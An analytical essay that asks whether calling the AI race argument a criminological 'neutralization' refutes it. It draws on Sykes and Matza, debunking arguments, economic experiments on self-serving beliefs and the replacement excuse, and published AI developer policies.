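# Does calling a justification a "neutralization" refute it? The case of AI race arguments

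## What a neutralization is and what an AI race argument claims

In criminology, a neutralization is a justification or excuse that lets people avoid guilt when they break a norm they still accept. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza introduced the idea in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency, and researchers have since used it to study fraud, smoking, illegal file sharing and killing in war. AI developers often say that they have to build dangerous systems because rivals will build them anyway, with worse results. Critics of the AI industry now apply the idea of neutralization to this race argument.

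Calling the race argument a neutralization does not by itself refute it, though it may sound like a refutation. A belief can be true even if it is very convenient for the people who hold it, and Sykes and Matza were careful about this.

### Breaking a rule one believes in

In the 1950s a leading account of delinquency held that young offenders live by an upside-down morality. The sociologist Albert Cohen described a delinquent subculture whose code contradicts middle-class values point by point. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, thought this could not be right for most delinquents. A boy who really believed that stealing was good would feel like a martyr when the police caught him, and many such boys feel guilty instead. Many also admire honest people. They are choosy about victims, too: they don't steal from friends, and they don't vandalize a church of their own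 faith, which is odd behavior for someone who sees nothing wrong with theft or vandalism. And no child grows up out of reach of the parents, teachers and police who condemn what he does. (Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt was clinical or impressionistic, and asked readers to weigh it with caution.)

That leaves the question of why people break laws they believe in. Sykes and Matza start from the fact that norms have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but a soldier may kill an enemy in combat, and may not kill him once he is captured. Criminal law also allows exceptions, such as self-defense, necessity, insanity and compulsion. The delinquent learns further exceptions from the people around him and finds them convincing, though the courts and most of society do not recognize them. Sykes and Matza call this "an unrecognized extension of defenses to crimes". A boy can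 accept the rule against vandalism and still break it if he thinks it doesn't cover a particular school or teacher.

They sort these extra exceptions into five techniques.

| Technique | What the delinquent tells himself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Forces outside my control made me do it | Unloving parents and a slum neighborhood pushed me into crime |
| Denial of injury | It did no real harm | I was only "borrowing" the car |
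| Denial of the victim | He deserved it | The store owner I stole from is a crook |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who blame me are no better | The police are corrupt and the teachers play favorites |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owed it to people who matter more | I had to help a buddy, whatever the law says |

Sykes and Matza offered all this as a hypothesis. They described the existing research as scattered and fragmentary, and they did not think the techniques always work, because many delinquents still feel ashamed when someone calls them to account.

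### Truth was not the subject

Twice in a seven-page paper, Sykes and Matza stop to say that they are not asking whether the delinquent is right.

"Techniques of Neutralization" first sets aside the question of whether a justification is true in its discussion of denial of responsibility. The paper notes that a delinquent who blames his slum neighborhood sounds a lot like a sociologist, and a footnote adds that delinquents often show a surprising command of sociological explanations for their own behavior. It then says, "It is not the validity of this orientation that concerns us here", and focuses on how the belief deflects blame. If "neutralization" had meant "false claim", applying the term to the delinquent's explanation would have meant declaring a good part of sociology false too.

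Sykes and Matza make this point a second time when they discuss condemnation of the condemners, in which the delinquent claims that the police are brutal and that success is a matter of pull or luck. They call this outlook jaundiced, but they say that its validity matters less than its function in turning disapproval aside. Some police forces are corrupt, and a boy who believed this about such a force would be right. He could still use that belief to quiet his conscience before he broke a window.

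They don't say in general whether justifications of the other three kinds are true. They note that society sometimes agrees with the delinquent's denial of injury, for instance about truancy and pranks. They go further on higher loyalties and treat the dilemma as one that law-abiding people would recognize, since the boy who won't inform on a friend believes in both the law and the friendship.

Sykes and Matza define these justifications as ones that the delinquent sees as valid but the legal system or society at large does not. A justification therefore counts as a neutralization partly because other people reject it. Those people can be wrong, so the original theory does not imply that neutralizations are false, although a critic could read the definition that way. It does not imply that they are true either. Sykes and Matza wanted to know how a boy gets past his own scruples, and a silly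 belief may help him do that as well as a sound one.

### Excuses, justifications and the order of events

Sykes and Matza call all five techniques "justifications", which blurs a distinction that matters for AI. An excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full blame, while a justification denies that the act was wrong. A driver who runs a red light because his brakes failed has an excuse. If he runs it to get a dying passenger to a hospital, he perhaps has a justification. Of the five techniques, denial of responsibility produces excuses and denial of the victim produces justifications.

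People offer the race argument both as an excuse and as a justification, sometimes at once. A developer who says "competition leaves us no choice" is making an excuse, and so concedes that building the system is wrong. A developer who says "the world is safer with us in the race" is offering a justification, without conceding this. A critic can answer the excuse by showing that the developer did have a choice, but to answer the justification, the critic has to show that the world is not safer with the developer in the race, or that being safer is not enough to justify building the system.

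The other distinction concerns timing. Sykes and Matza noted that people usually describe such justifications as rationalizations, meaning something the offender comes up with after the act to protect himself from blame. They proposed that the justification often comes before the act and makes it possible. On this usage a neutralization, unlike a rationalization, is among the causes of the act.

An ordinary reason also comes before an act and helps to cause it, so it can be hard to distinguish from a neutralization, and not only for delinquents. Suppose a researcher becomes persuaded of the race argument and then founds an AI company. According to the theory, if the argument was a neutralization, her motive was something else, such as money, curiosity or ambition, and the argument only removed a restraint. If the argument was her reason, it also supplied the motive. An outsider cannot determine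 which it was from the order of events alone.

Later writers have mostly stopped insisting on the order. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019) treat "neutralization" and "rationalization" as the same thing because the literature increasingly uses the terms interchangeably. They note that the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes, who revised the theory in 2005, saw the difference between the two as the theory's biggest stumbling point.

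### "Someone else will" in the catalog

Kaptein and van Helvoort also provide the closest link between the criminology and the AI debate. They searched the literature on deviance, psychology, business ethics and management for examples of neutralizations, grouped similar ones together, and ended up with 1,251. They sorted these into four categories, twelve techniques and sixty subtechniques. To check the sorting, they asked nine academics and practitioners to classify thirty random examples, and the subtechniques chosen matched their own in 85% of cases.

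One entry in Kaptein and van Helvoort's catalog is nearly the same as the race argument. People argue "that if they do not do it someone else will and in a worse ...". Other entries contain parts of the argument. The catalog lists "Why should I be the first?" among the ways of shifting responsibility to others, along with the complaint that one person's good behavior changes nothing unless other people stop too. It lists "I had no other choice" among the ways of blaming limited options.

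Some of Kaptein and van Helvoort's categories assume that the speaker is wrong, so it is less clear than with Sykes and Matza whether a place in the catalog counts against an argument's truth. One such category is "distorting the facts". Under limited options, Kaptein and van Helvoort include people who claim to face a dilemma when they have more alternatives. But they put the "someone else will" line under "negating the norm", which they describe as disputing the norm without distorting the facts. By their classification, then, a person can use the line without getting any fact wrong.

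The catalog does rest on a different assumption, that the behavior being justified is deviant. Kaptein and van Helvoort included only examples that people use to justify or excuse deviant behavior, which for them includes immoral, unethical and criminal behavior. They would leave out a surgeon's statement that "if I don't operate, someone less skilled will," because nobody thinks that operating is deviant. So a critic who places the race argument in the catalog has already decided that building risky AI breaks a norm, presumably the norm against exposing other people to grave danger. That may well be right, but it is a large part of what developers and their critics disagree about, and citing the catalog cannot settle it.

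### Five premises and a conclusion

Developers rarely write the race argument out in full. As a justification, it needs something like this:

1. The rivalry premise: others will build the technology if we do not.
2. The replacement premise: our staying out would not reduce or usefully delay the danger.
3. The comparative premise: the outcome is better if we take part than if only our rivals do.
4. The no-alternative premise: no available option, such as a mutual halt or regulation, would do better.
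5. The moral premise: if the first four premises hold, imposing the risk on other people is permissible.

Conclusion: we may build it.

The first premise, "others will build it," gives a developer almost no justification on its own, though people often stop there in conversation. Suppose the others would build it three years later. That might be long enough to learn how to build it safely, in which case the rivalry premise is true and the replacement premise is false.

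The comparative premise is a further claim, because a careful developer might run safer systems than its rivals but also make them hurry by competing. Whether the world is better off depends on the size of each effect. Even if the developer's participation is clearly better than leaving the field to its rivals, other options may be better still. Similarly, driving home drunk may be safer than letting an even drunker friend drive, but taking a taxi may be an option too.

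The first four premises are claims about what is or would be true, but the fifth is a moral claim, which no amount of evidence about competitors can establish. A person could accept the first four and still hold that no company may risk people's lives without their consent. By contrast, the business ethics philosopher Joseph Heath holds that some excuses that appeal to competition are legitimate.

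### One developer's version

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published an unusually explicit version of the race argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the edition that took effect on July 8. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier editions, the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in.

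In the central passage, Anthropic argues that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures while others moved forward" without strong protections, the world could end up in more danger. The least careful companies would then set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones would no longer be in a position to do useful safety research.

The passage includes the rivalry premise as a supposition. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so in July 2026 the company was offering a forecast. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values it wants its models to have, also argues from a supposition. It calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" and opens the case for it with "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

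Anthropic states the comparative premise most openly, though it hedges with "could". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the reasoning behind the premise in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He thinks the odds of disaster from AI depend heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, it matters a great deal which developers are at the front.

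The replacement premise is harder to find. The closest thing to it is the word "unavoidably" in a footnote. There, Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A reader who thinks a pause at one leading company would slow the others or buy useful time will want evidence that those risks are unavoidable. The passage on pausing does not estimate how much delay a pause would bring.

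Parts of the same document count against the no-alternative premise. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide safety recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. It also promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, it will delay its own work as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. These are alternatives to racing, and the company says it favors them in the right circumstances. The passage on pausing compares continuing only with a pause in which a single developer stops and the rest carry on, and it gives no reason to think that nothing better than racing is available in the meantime.

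The AI safety researcher Irving (2026) describes another kind of unilateral pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company halts its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if its competitors do not also pause. A defender of the race argument would have to show that this kind of pause is also worse than continuing.

Amodei comes closer to asserting the missing premise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Only the first reason is a race argument.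 His statement about stopping limits that argument, because a developer who would stop on concluding that AI cannot be built safely is not justifying its work by pointing to rivals alone.

Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks development should resume, as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland therefore accepts a race argument as a fallback, but he disputes the no-alternative premise and would try a pause and negotiation first.

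Anthropic does not state the remaining premise, the moral one. It does commit to explaining whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, which means weighing benefits and harms to the world as a whole. The framework contains no argument on the separate question of whether a company may run such a risk on behalf of people who have had no say in it.

A criminologist might understandably recognize the pattern in AI race arguments. Anthropic accepts the rule against endangering others, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls building the technology too fast "reckless", and warns that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or hands AI to authoritarian powers. Both Anthropic and Amodei accept the rule but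 describe circumstances in which it does not forbid what they are doing. The delinquents described in 1957 reasoned the same way, as does a soldier who accepts the rule against killing and fires at an enemy in combat.

But suppose the critics are right that people at AI companies rely on the race argument to do with a clear conscience what they already wanted to do. Which of the five premises, if any, would that give us reason to doubt?

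## The case that the label discredits the argument

Some critics would say that the label "neutralization" gives us reason to doubt nearly all race arguments. In their view, when a developer believes the race argument because it suits him, his belief is evidence about his interests but not about his rivals. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social consequences of AI, calls race talk "simply a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding".

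AI companies benefit from race arguments. The AI Now Institute says in a report that companies which present themselves as champions in a contest between civilizations escape "regulatory friction" and come to look "too strategically important to fail". They can also make money from national defense. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI firms with Pentagon ties had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Defense Department work in the last fiscal year. That is a lot of money for the firms, though a small share of a defense budget of nearly $1 trillion.

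Race talk can also narrow the range of policies that lawmakers consider. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Of the 21 witnesses, the great majority represented the technology industry. Leach found that participants used their accounts of AI's future to argue for particular kinds of governance, and cast the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. If lawmakers come to believe that racing is the only option, they have accepted the no-alternative premise without anyone having argued for it.

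The race argument is useful to the people who make it, but that doesn't show that they believe it because it is useful. Companies that make seat belts profit from the belief that seat belts save lives, and they presumably believe it because of the crash data. The word "cover" also suggests that the AI companies know the argument is wrong, whereas a person who neutralizes has to believe his own justification for it to ease his conscience. If the companies are lying, we can stop taking their word for it, but the critic needs a longer argument if they have convinced themselves.

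### How a debunking argument works

Philosophers call this longer argument a debunking argument. As Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, points out, people have used such arguments against beliefs about religion, color, morality, mathematics and time. What they have in common is a step from a claim about what explains a belief to a poor verdict on how well supported it is. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, analyzes the kind that appeals to the evolutionary origins of our values. Its skeleton is short:

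1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth of the claim.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it would have led to a different belief had the facts been different. A thermometer with a stuck needle does not track the temperature, even when its reading happens to be correct, because it would show the same reading at any temperature.

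Applied to the race argument, the causal premise is that developers believe the world is safer with them in the race because this belief lets them pursue money, status or fascinating work with a clear conscience. The epistemic premise is that the belief would have been just as comforting if it were false. It follows that the developers' belief is unjustified. (It does not follow that the belief is false, and a critic who says so commits the genetic fallacy.)

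This conclusion is about the developers' thinking, and it matters to the rest of us if we have only their word to go on. In the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends debunking in such cases. If someone can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether he first came to believe it while drunk or because of a bet. But people who believe that a Ouija board puts them in touch with the dead have no such proof. They lose their only reason for believing it once they learn that their own tiny, unnoticed muscle movements push the glass around. Boudry also gives the example of a friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone. If you find out that the friend suffers from delusions of persecution, you stop taking the claim seriously, although it could still be true.

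The premises of the race argument differ in how much they resemble the Ouija board. Anyone can see that several companies and countries are building advanced AI, so the rivalry premise has support that does not depend on any developer's honesty. The critic's argument has the most force against the comparative premise, that a company is more careful than its rivals. That claim rests partly on things outsiders can't see, such as how staff respond when a safety test goes badly the week before a launch, so the public often has to take the company's word for it.

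Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics presuppose objective truths about value, since otherwise there would be nothing for our beliefs to get wrong. That presupposition is harmless for the first four premises of the race argument, because there is a fact about, for example, whether rivals would slow down. But a critic who wants to debunk the moral premise, the developer's belief that imposing the risk is permissible, seems to need an objective fact about permissibility, and many philosophers doubt that such facts exist.

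### Writing the conclusion first

The AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2007) reaches a similar conclusion through a story in *The Bottom Line*. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and various unreliable signs hint at which. A client hires a clever arguer to make the case for box B. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a blank page that box B therefore contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favor box B.

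Nothing the arguer adds above that line can make it more likely that box B holds the diamond, because the conclusion is already written and the diamond doesn't move. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky asks us to picture many possible worlds in which an arguer has written the same conclusion. The diamond is in the other box in some fixed percentage of those worlds, and that percentage depends on what led the arguer to write the conclusion, which in this case was a fee.

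Suppose an engineer decides to start an AI company because the work is thrilling and could make her rich. Afterwards she looks for a reason why this is good for the world, and finds the race argument. She would have started the company whether or not her rivals would have slowed down along with her, so her conclusion that she should start it is no evidence about whether they would have.

The signs she lists may all be genuine, though. A clever arguer for box B can do his job without lying, by leaving out the signs that favor box A. So readers need to check what a suspect argument leaves out. Anthropic's published case for not pausing alone has such gaps. For example, it doesn't estimate how much delay a pause would bring. A paid arguer might well leave those gaps, but so might an honest author who wanted to keep a company policy short.

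In a comment below *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky says that his point was about how much we should trust our own conclusions, and that it was not a "Fully General Counterargument" for dismissing what other people say. He does allow that readers should watch for one-sided selection in other people's articles. Read this way, the essay is mainly advice to the engineer, who can at least try to remember whether the conclusion came before the reasons, while an outside critic has to guess.

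Starting from a conclusion may not be as bad as it sounds. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, says that people usually argue by reaching a conclusion intuitively, looking for a chain of reasoning to support it, then checking the chain and discarding whatever is defective. Mathematicians often work this way, and their theorems are no worse for it. But if a mathematician skips the check, colleagues will soon catch any errors. Errors in AI race arguments are harder to catch because nobody can observe the world both with and without a given company in the race, so a mistaken premise comparing the two may survive for a long time.

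### Thinking badly of people you can take from

All of this assumes that self-interest really does shape what people believe about their rivals. Economists have tested something close to that.

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, devised a "corruption game" between an Allocator and a Seller. In one version, each player starts with ten tokens. The Allocator decides how to redivide the twenty tokens, and at the same time the Seller chooses the terms on which the experimenter will buy them all. He can choose 1.50 Argentine pesos per token, or 0.50 pesos per token plus a side payment of 5 pesos for himself, which works much like a bribe. Some Allocators could move up to eight tokens and others only two. The Sellers didn't know about this limit, and the Allocators knew that they didn't, so an Allocator couldn't infer anything from her limit about what her Seller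 would do.

Even so, 85% of the Allocators who could take eight tokens thought their own Seller had taken the side payment, compared with 48% of those who could take only two. This gap appeared although a correct guess earned them 5 pesos. It looks like a small-scale example of the critic's causal premise, because people who stood to gain more at someone's expense had a lower opinion of him.

Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, then checked which group's estimates were wrong. In that version, 66% of the Sellers had taken the side payment. Allocators who could take a lot had estimated 64% on average, and those who could take little had estimated 48%. So the group with the stronger motive for cynicism was about right, and the other group was too trusting.

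To check this, Ging-Jehli and colleagues ran the game again in Zurich with 212 players. They also gave the instructions to 55 neutral observers, who did not play and were paid for accurately guessing the share of corrupt Sellers. The observers guessed 46% and the Allocators who could take eight tokens guessed 47%, while the true share was 42%.

| Study | Allocators | Thought their own Seller took the payment (could take 2 / could take 8) | Average estimate of the share who took it (could take 2 / could take 8) | Actual share |
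|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | 65 | 48% / 85% | 48% / 64% | 66% |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | 106 | 19% / 49% | 33% / 47% | 42% |
| Verrina | 59 | 86% / 57% | no significant difference | 80% |

The last row comes from *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2023). Verrina ran a similar game in Cologne, with more players and more neutral wording than the original, and found the opposite effect. Allocators who could take only a little were more suspicious of their Sellers than those who could take a lot. Verrina also discusses a third replication, by Ahumada and colleagues, which found a marginal effect in the original direction on one measure and nothing significant on the main one. Verrina concludes that self-serving beliefs about other people in strategic settings are sensitive and hard to capture.

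Ging-Jehli and colleagues offer a small model of why an incentive to take might leave people with accurate beliefs. Call the players Ann and Bob. Ann takes a share *x* of the money and Bob keeps 1 − *x*. Apart from the costs of fooling herself, her satisfaction is

*v*(*x*) + *d* · *v*(1 − *x*)

where *v* converts money into satisfaction and *d* is how deserving she believes Bob to be. If Ann lowers her opinion of Bob, *d* falls and so does her satisfaction, because she enjoys his share less. She therefore never gains by thinking him worse than he is. She can gain by thinking him better than he is, but the more she takes, the less he has left for her to feel good about. In this model, the chance to take more doesn't make Ann cynical. It removes a reason to flatter Bob.

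The model has no separate term for guilt, which is an important limitation here because it rules out from the start what the critic suspects. Its designers acknowledge that it is not general. Their data, however, are harder for the critic to dismiss.

The nearest thing to an arms race in this literature is the first experiment by Ging-Jehli and colleagues, with 240 participants. Ann and Bob each have ten chips. Ann moves first and can take as many of Bob's chips as she likes. Bob can then take chips back, but he must spend one of his own for every two he takes, so taking all his chips makes Ann safe as well as richer. Believing that Bob would have taken her chips makes it easier for her to do this with a clear conscience. Of the 80 participants who played Ann, 50 took everything.

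On average, the Anns guessed that Bob would take 6.7 chips if they left him alone. Neutral observers guessed 6.3, and the Bobs took 5.6. The differences are not statistically significant, though with 80 people in each role the experiment could have missed a small bias. The Anns who took everything expected Bob to take 8.2 chips, while the rest expected 4.2. A critic may see excuses in that gap, but it would also appear if the people who feared Bob more were more likely to strike first.

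The Bobs took 5.6 chips on average from an Ann who left them alone, 8.5 from an Ann who took two of theirs, and 9.7 from an Ann who took four. They could take slightly more in the last two cases, but not enough to explain the difference. Taking even a few chips made Ann's low opinion of Bob more accurate. If AI developers respond to one another in the same way, the rivalry premise could be true partly because so many of them believe it and act on it.

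Overall, these experiments give little support to a critic who says that AI companies exaggerate how determined their rivals are. However, Ging-Jehli and colleagues cite many psychological studies in which people think too highly of themselves, expect too much of the future and overrate their control over events. If developers err in the same direction, they are more likely to overrate their own carefulness than to be too pessimistic about their rivals. Overrating their own carefulness would be an error about the comparative premise.

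Self-serving judgment also seems easier to find when people evaluate a thing than when they evaluate an opponent. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered advisers a commission for recommending one of two options to a client. Advisers who learned which option paid the commission before comparing the two gave more biased advice than those who learned it afterwards. Apparently it is easier to fool yourself while you are still making up your mind. This suggests asking whether a particular developer accepted the race argument before or after she had a stake in it. The answer won't settle the matter, since she may have been ambitious before she owned any shares, but it is better evidence than the fact that she has a stake now.

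### "Someone else will" in the laboratory

Other experiments look at whether the excuse changes what people do. Economists call it the replacement excuse.

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments on people who could profit from a selfish act and knew that somebody else might do it if they declined. In the 2017 working-paper version, they report that the excuse that somebody else might do it made no difference where a social norm marked the act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could do it in their place. In the published version, they say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

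Bartling and Özdemir found that the excuse had its effect where the rule was missing. This fits poorly with the theory of neutralization, which implies that an excuse should be most useful where the rule is clear. In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, a talk about this research, Bartling (2015) says that when a clear norm condemns an act, people focus on their own conduct and behave as though nothing else counts. If that holds outside the laboratory, the race argument can work because society has no clear norm about building risky AI. Everyone agrees that it is wrong to endanger strangers for profit, but far fewer people agree that training a large AI model does this.

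Some evidence points the other way. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) describes a market experiment by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman in which moral behavior collapsed completely once the replacement excuse was available. The participants agreed with a norm against acting on the excuse and then acted on it anyway, which makes them much closer to Sykes and Matza's delinquents.

In an experiment by Danzer and Holzmann, 2,369 people in Germany made choices about everyday purchases. One choice was between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85, with 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a train for €110, with 24 kilograms. The trip was hypothetical, but for a randomly chosen fifth of the participants, one decision had real consequences. It either paid them the price difference or funded a donation to cut emissions. Some participants also read that the flight would leave anyway and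 that someone else might take it if they didn't.

That sentence made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who had read nothing extra. A similar sentence raised the choice of an ordinary cotton T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, which is only marginally significant, and had no significant effect on the choice of apples from New Zealand over German ones. Neutral facts about the same products, without the excuse, made no significant difference. These preliminary results suggest that the excuse has a modest effect on some choices. Readers of the excuse about flying also raised their estimate of how many other people would fly, by 3.7 points. Danzer and Holzmann point out that the excuse is easy to rebut, because airlines and shops supply less of what people stop buying. In the race argument's terms, the replacement premise is true of today's flight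 but no longer holds once airlines adjust next year's timetable.

In another experiment, the excuse was often correct. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020) offered people money to agree to the killing of a mouse. Some people decided alone, about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. People in groups took the money more often, but anyone who expected another member to accept had good reason to think refusing would save no mice. The experiment shows that people behave worse when they think their choice won't matter, but not that they talked themselves into thinking so.

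People can also easily blame the wrong feature of a setting for how others behave in it. An influential 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech seemed to show that trading in markets erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect, but after adding further conditions they found that repeated play caused it, not the market. A critic who sees people behave badly in a competitive industry and blames their excuses could be making a similar mistake.

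### They cannot all be the careful one

One can debunk the comparative premise without appealing to psychology. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both companies say their purpose is to make advanced AI go well for humanity. If several rivals each say the world is safest with their own company in the lead, at most one is right. So whatever process leads people at AI companies to this belief usually leads them to a false one. Someone at such a company who holds the belief should ask why she would be an exception.

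As it stands, this proves less than it seems to, because the race argument requires only that the outcome be better with a developer than without it. Several developers can be right about that at once, even if only one of them is the safest.

Suppose four developers are equally likely to get to powerful AI first, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the first developer wins, 10% if the second does, 20% if the third does and 40% if the fourth does. The overall risk is the average, 18.75%. If the 5% developer drops out, the risk rises to about 23%, so that developer is right to think that it makes the world safer. The 10% developer is right too, since the risk without it would be about 22%. But if the 20% developer drops out, the risk falls slightly, to about 18%, and without the 40% developer it falls below 12%. If all four make the comparative claim, two are right and two are wrong. In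 this setup, a developer makes the world safer only if its risk is below the average for the others, which can't be true of all four.

The example favors developers because it leaves out the pressure to rush. If each additional competitor makes all the others cut corners, a developer has to be much safer than average for its presence to be a net benefit, and fewer developers will meet that standard.

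Developers have one good reply, which is that they might all be safer than some competitor outside the group. Three American companies could each truthfully say that the world is better off with them in the race than with an authoritarian government leading alone, and the danger from authoritarian states is one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping. But this only shows that some careful developer should be in the race. If two careful companies are already in it, the third still has to explain what it adds, and pointing to the authoritarian government doesn't explain that.

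The argument from symmetry has an advantage over the argument from motive because the critic doesn't have to know what anybody secretly wants. But it shows only that some of the developers are wrong, not which ones. A developer can answer it with evidence that its rivals couldn't equally well produce about themselves, preferably evidence that outsiders can check. A sincere feeling of being the responsible one doesn't count, because people at the other companies presumably have it too.

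### From averages to a particular company

Even if every experiment had come out as the critic hoped, the behavior of a student in Zurich with ten chips would be weak evidence about the head of an AI company. The players were competing for small sums. An executive may have a fortune at stake, which gives him a far stronger motive to deceive himself. But he also has more to lose by misjudging his competitors, and he has staff whose job is to study them. Nobody knows the net effect of these pressures, and we can't learn it from the experiments.

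Nor do averages diagnose individuals. Go back to the Allocators in Argentina who could take eight tokens. Out of every 100, 85 thought that their Seller was corrupt, and going by the other group, about 48 would have thought so anyway. If the extra opportunity made nobody less suspicious, then 37 of the 85 owed their suspicion to it, which is a bit under half. So even in the study that most favors the critic, someone who pointed at a suspicious Allocator and said "you only believe that because it suits you" would have been wrong more often than right. (With the figures from the Zurich replication, he would have been right about three times in five.)

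Arguments of this sort are also hard to limit to their intended targets. Kahane objects that evolutionary debunking arguments, which philosophers use against a few selected moral beliefs, would undermine nearly all our values if they worked. An argument from self-interest can have the same problem. AI companies have investors, but the institutes that criticize them have donors and reputations, and academics who warn about AI get invited to speak about it. A critic can correctly reply that the companies have far more at stake, but then the objection depends on the size of the interest, and merely having one is no longer enough to discredit a belief.

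The psychologist Fiery Cushman goes further and defends rationalization itself. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he argues that our instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that we can't inspect directly. When we act on them and then make up a reason, we turn some of this information into explicit beliefs that we can reason with later. For example, someone who recoils from a dish and then decides that it must have gone bad may well have learned something true about it, even though they made up the reason afterwards.

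This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rationalized beliefs are worthless, but it supports the race argument less. Habits and instincts carry information from past experience, either our own or our ancestors'. An entrepreneur's urge to press on when rivals are close may reflect hard experience of what happens to companies that hesitate. It can't reflect experience of AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. If her urge to build contains information, it is probably about what is good for the company.

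Some people with no company to defend accept parts of the same argument, whatever the critic shows about a developer who makes it. Lifland, for example, accepts it for the case where talks with China fail. In Zurich, observers with nothing to gain and Allocators with the most to gain guessed that almost the same share of Sellers were corrupt. If outsiders agree with developers about what rivals would do, showing that the developers had a motive to believe it only slightly weakens the support for the belief.

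## The case that an argument's origin does not decide its truth

Defenders of the race argument can also reply more broadly that its truth doesn't depend on why developers believe it. Whether a Chinese laboratory would follow an American one in slowing down depends on the Chinese laboratory, and neither an American executive's love of money nor her good intentions affects what it would do.

On this view, anyone who rejects the race argument because it is a neutralization commits the genetic fallacy. Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, describes the fallacy as arguing for a conclusion based solely on a claim's origin. A critic who mentions a company's investors and then discusses the evidence does not commit the fallacy, because the criticism does not rest solely on origin.

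According to Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says only that it probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Cohen and Nagel used the term for two mistakes. The first is assuming that whatever is logically simplest came first in time, and so inferring how language or government began without historical evidence. The second is giving the history of a science or an institution in place of an analysis of its logical structure. People now mostly use the term for a mistake similar to the second, giving the history of a belief in place of an assessment of it.

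In the same decade the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", how somebody came to think of a theory, from the "context of justification", how well the evidence supports it. Srinivasan notes that Reichenbach wrote his book in Istanbul in 1933, after losing his post in Berlin. He seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories because Jews had devised them. If Reichenbach is right, a physicist's ancestry belongs to the context of discovery and has no bearing on whether the physicist's theory is true.

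The cause of a belief can also be evidence for it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a driver believes that his car needs servicing because it is making a clunking noise. The noise both causes the belief and supports it. If he instead believes it because he wants an excuse to miss his in-laws' party, his belief has a cause but no support, though the car may still need servicing. A critic who calls the race argument a neutralization is saying that developers, like the driver avoiding the party, believe it because it gives them an excuse, but she has not yet examined whether the argument is true.

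### Explaining a mistake before finding one

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, so often met people who assumed that an opponent was wrong and then explained how the error came about that he invented a name for the habit, "Bulverism". Worldview Bulletin reprints his account of its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anybody.

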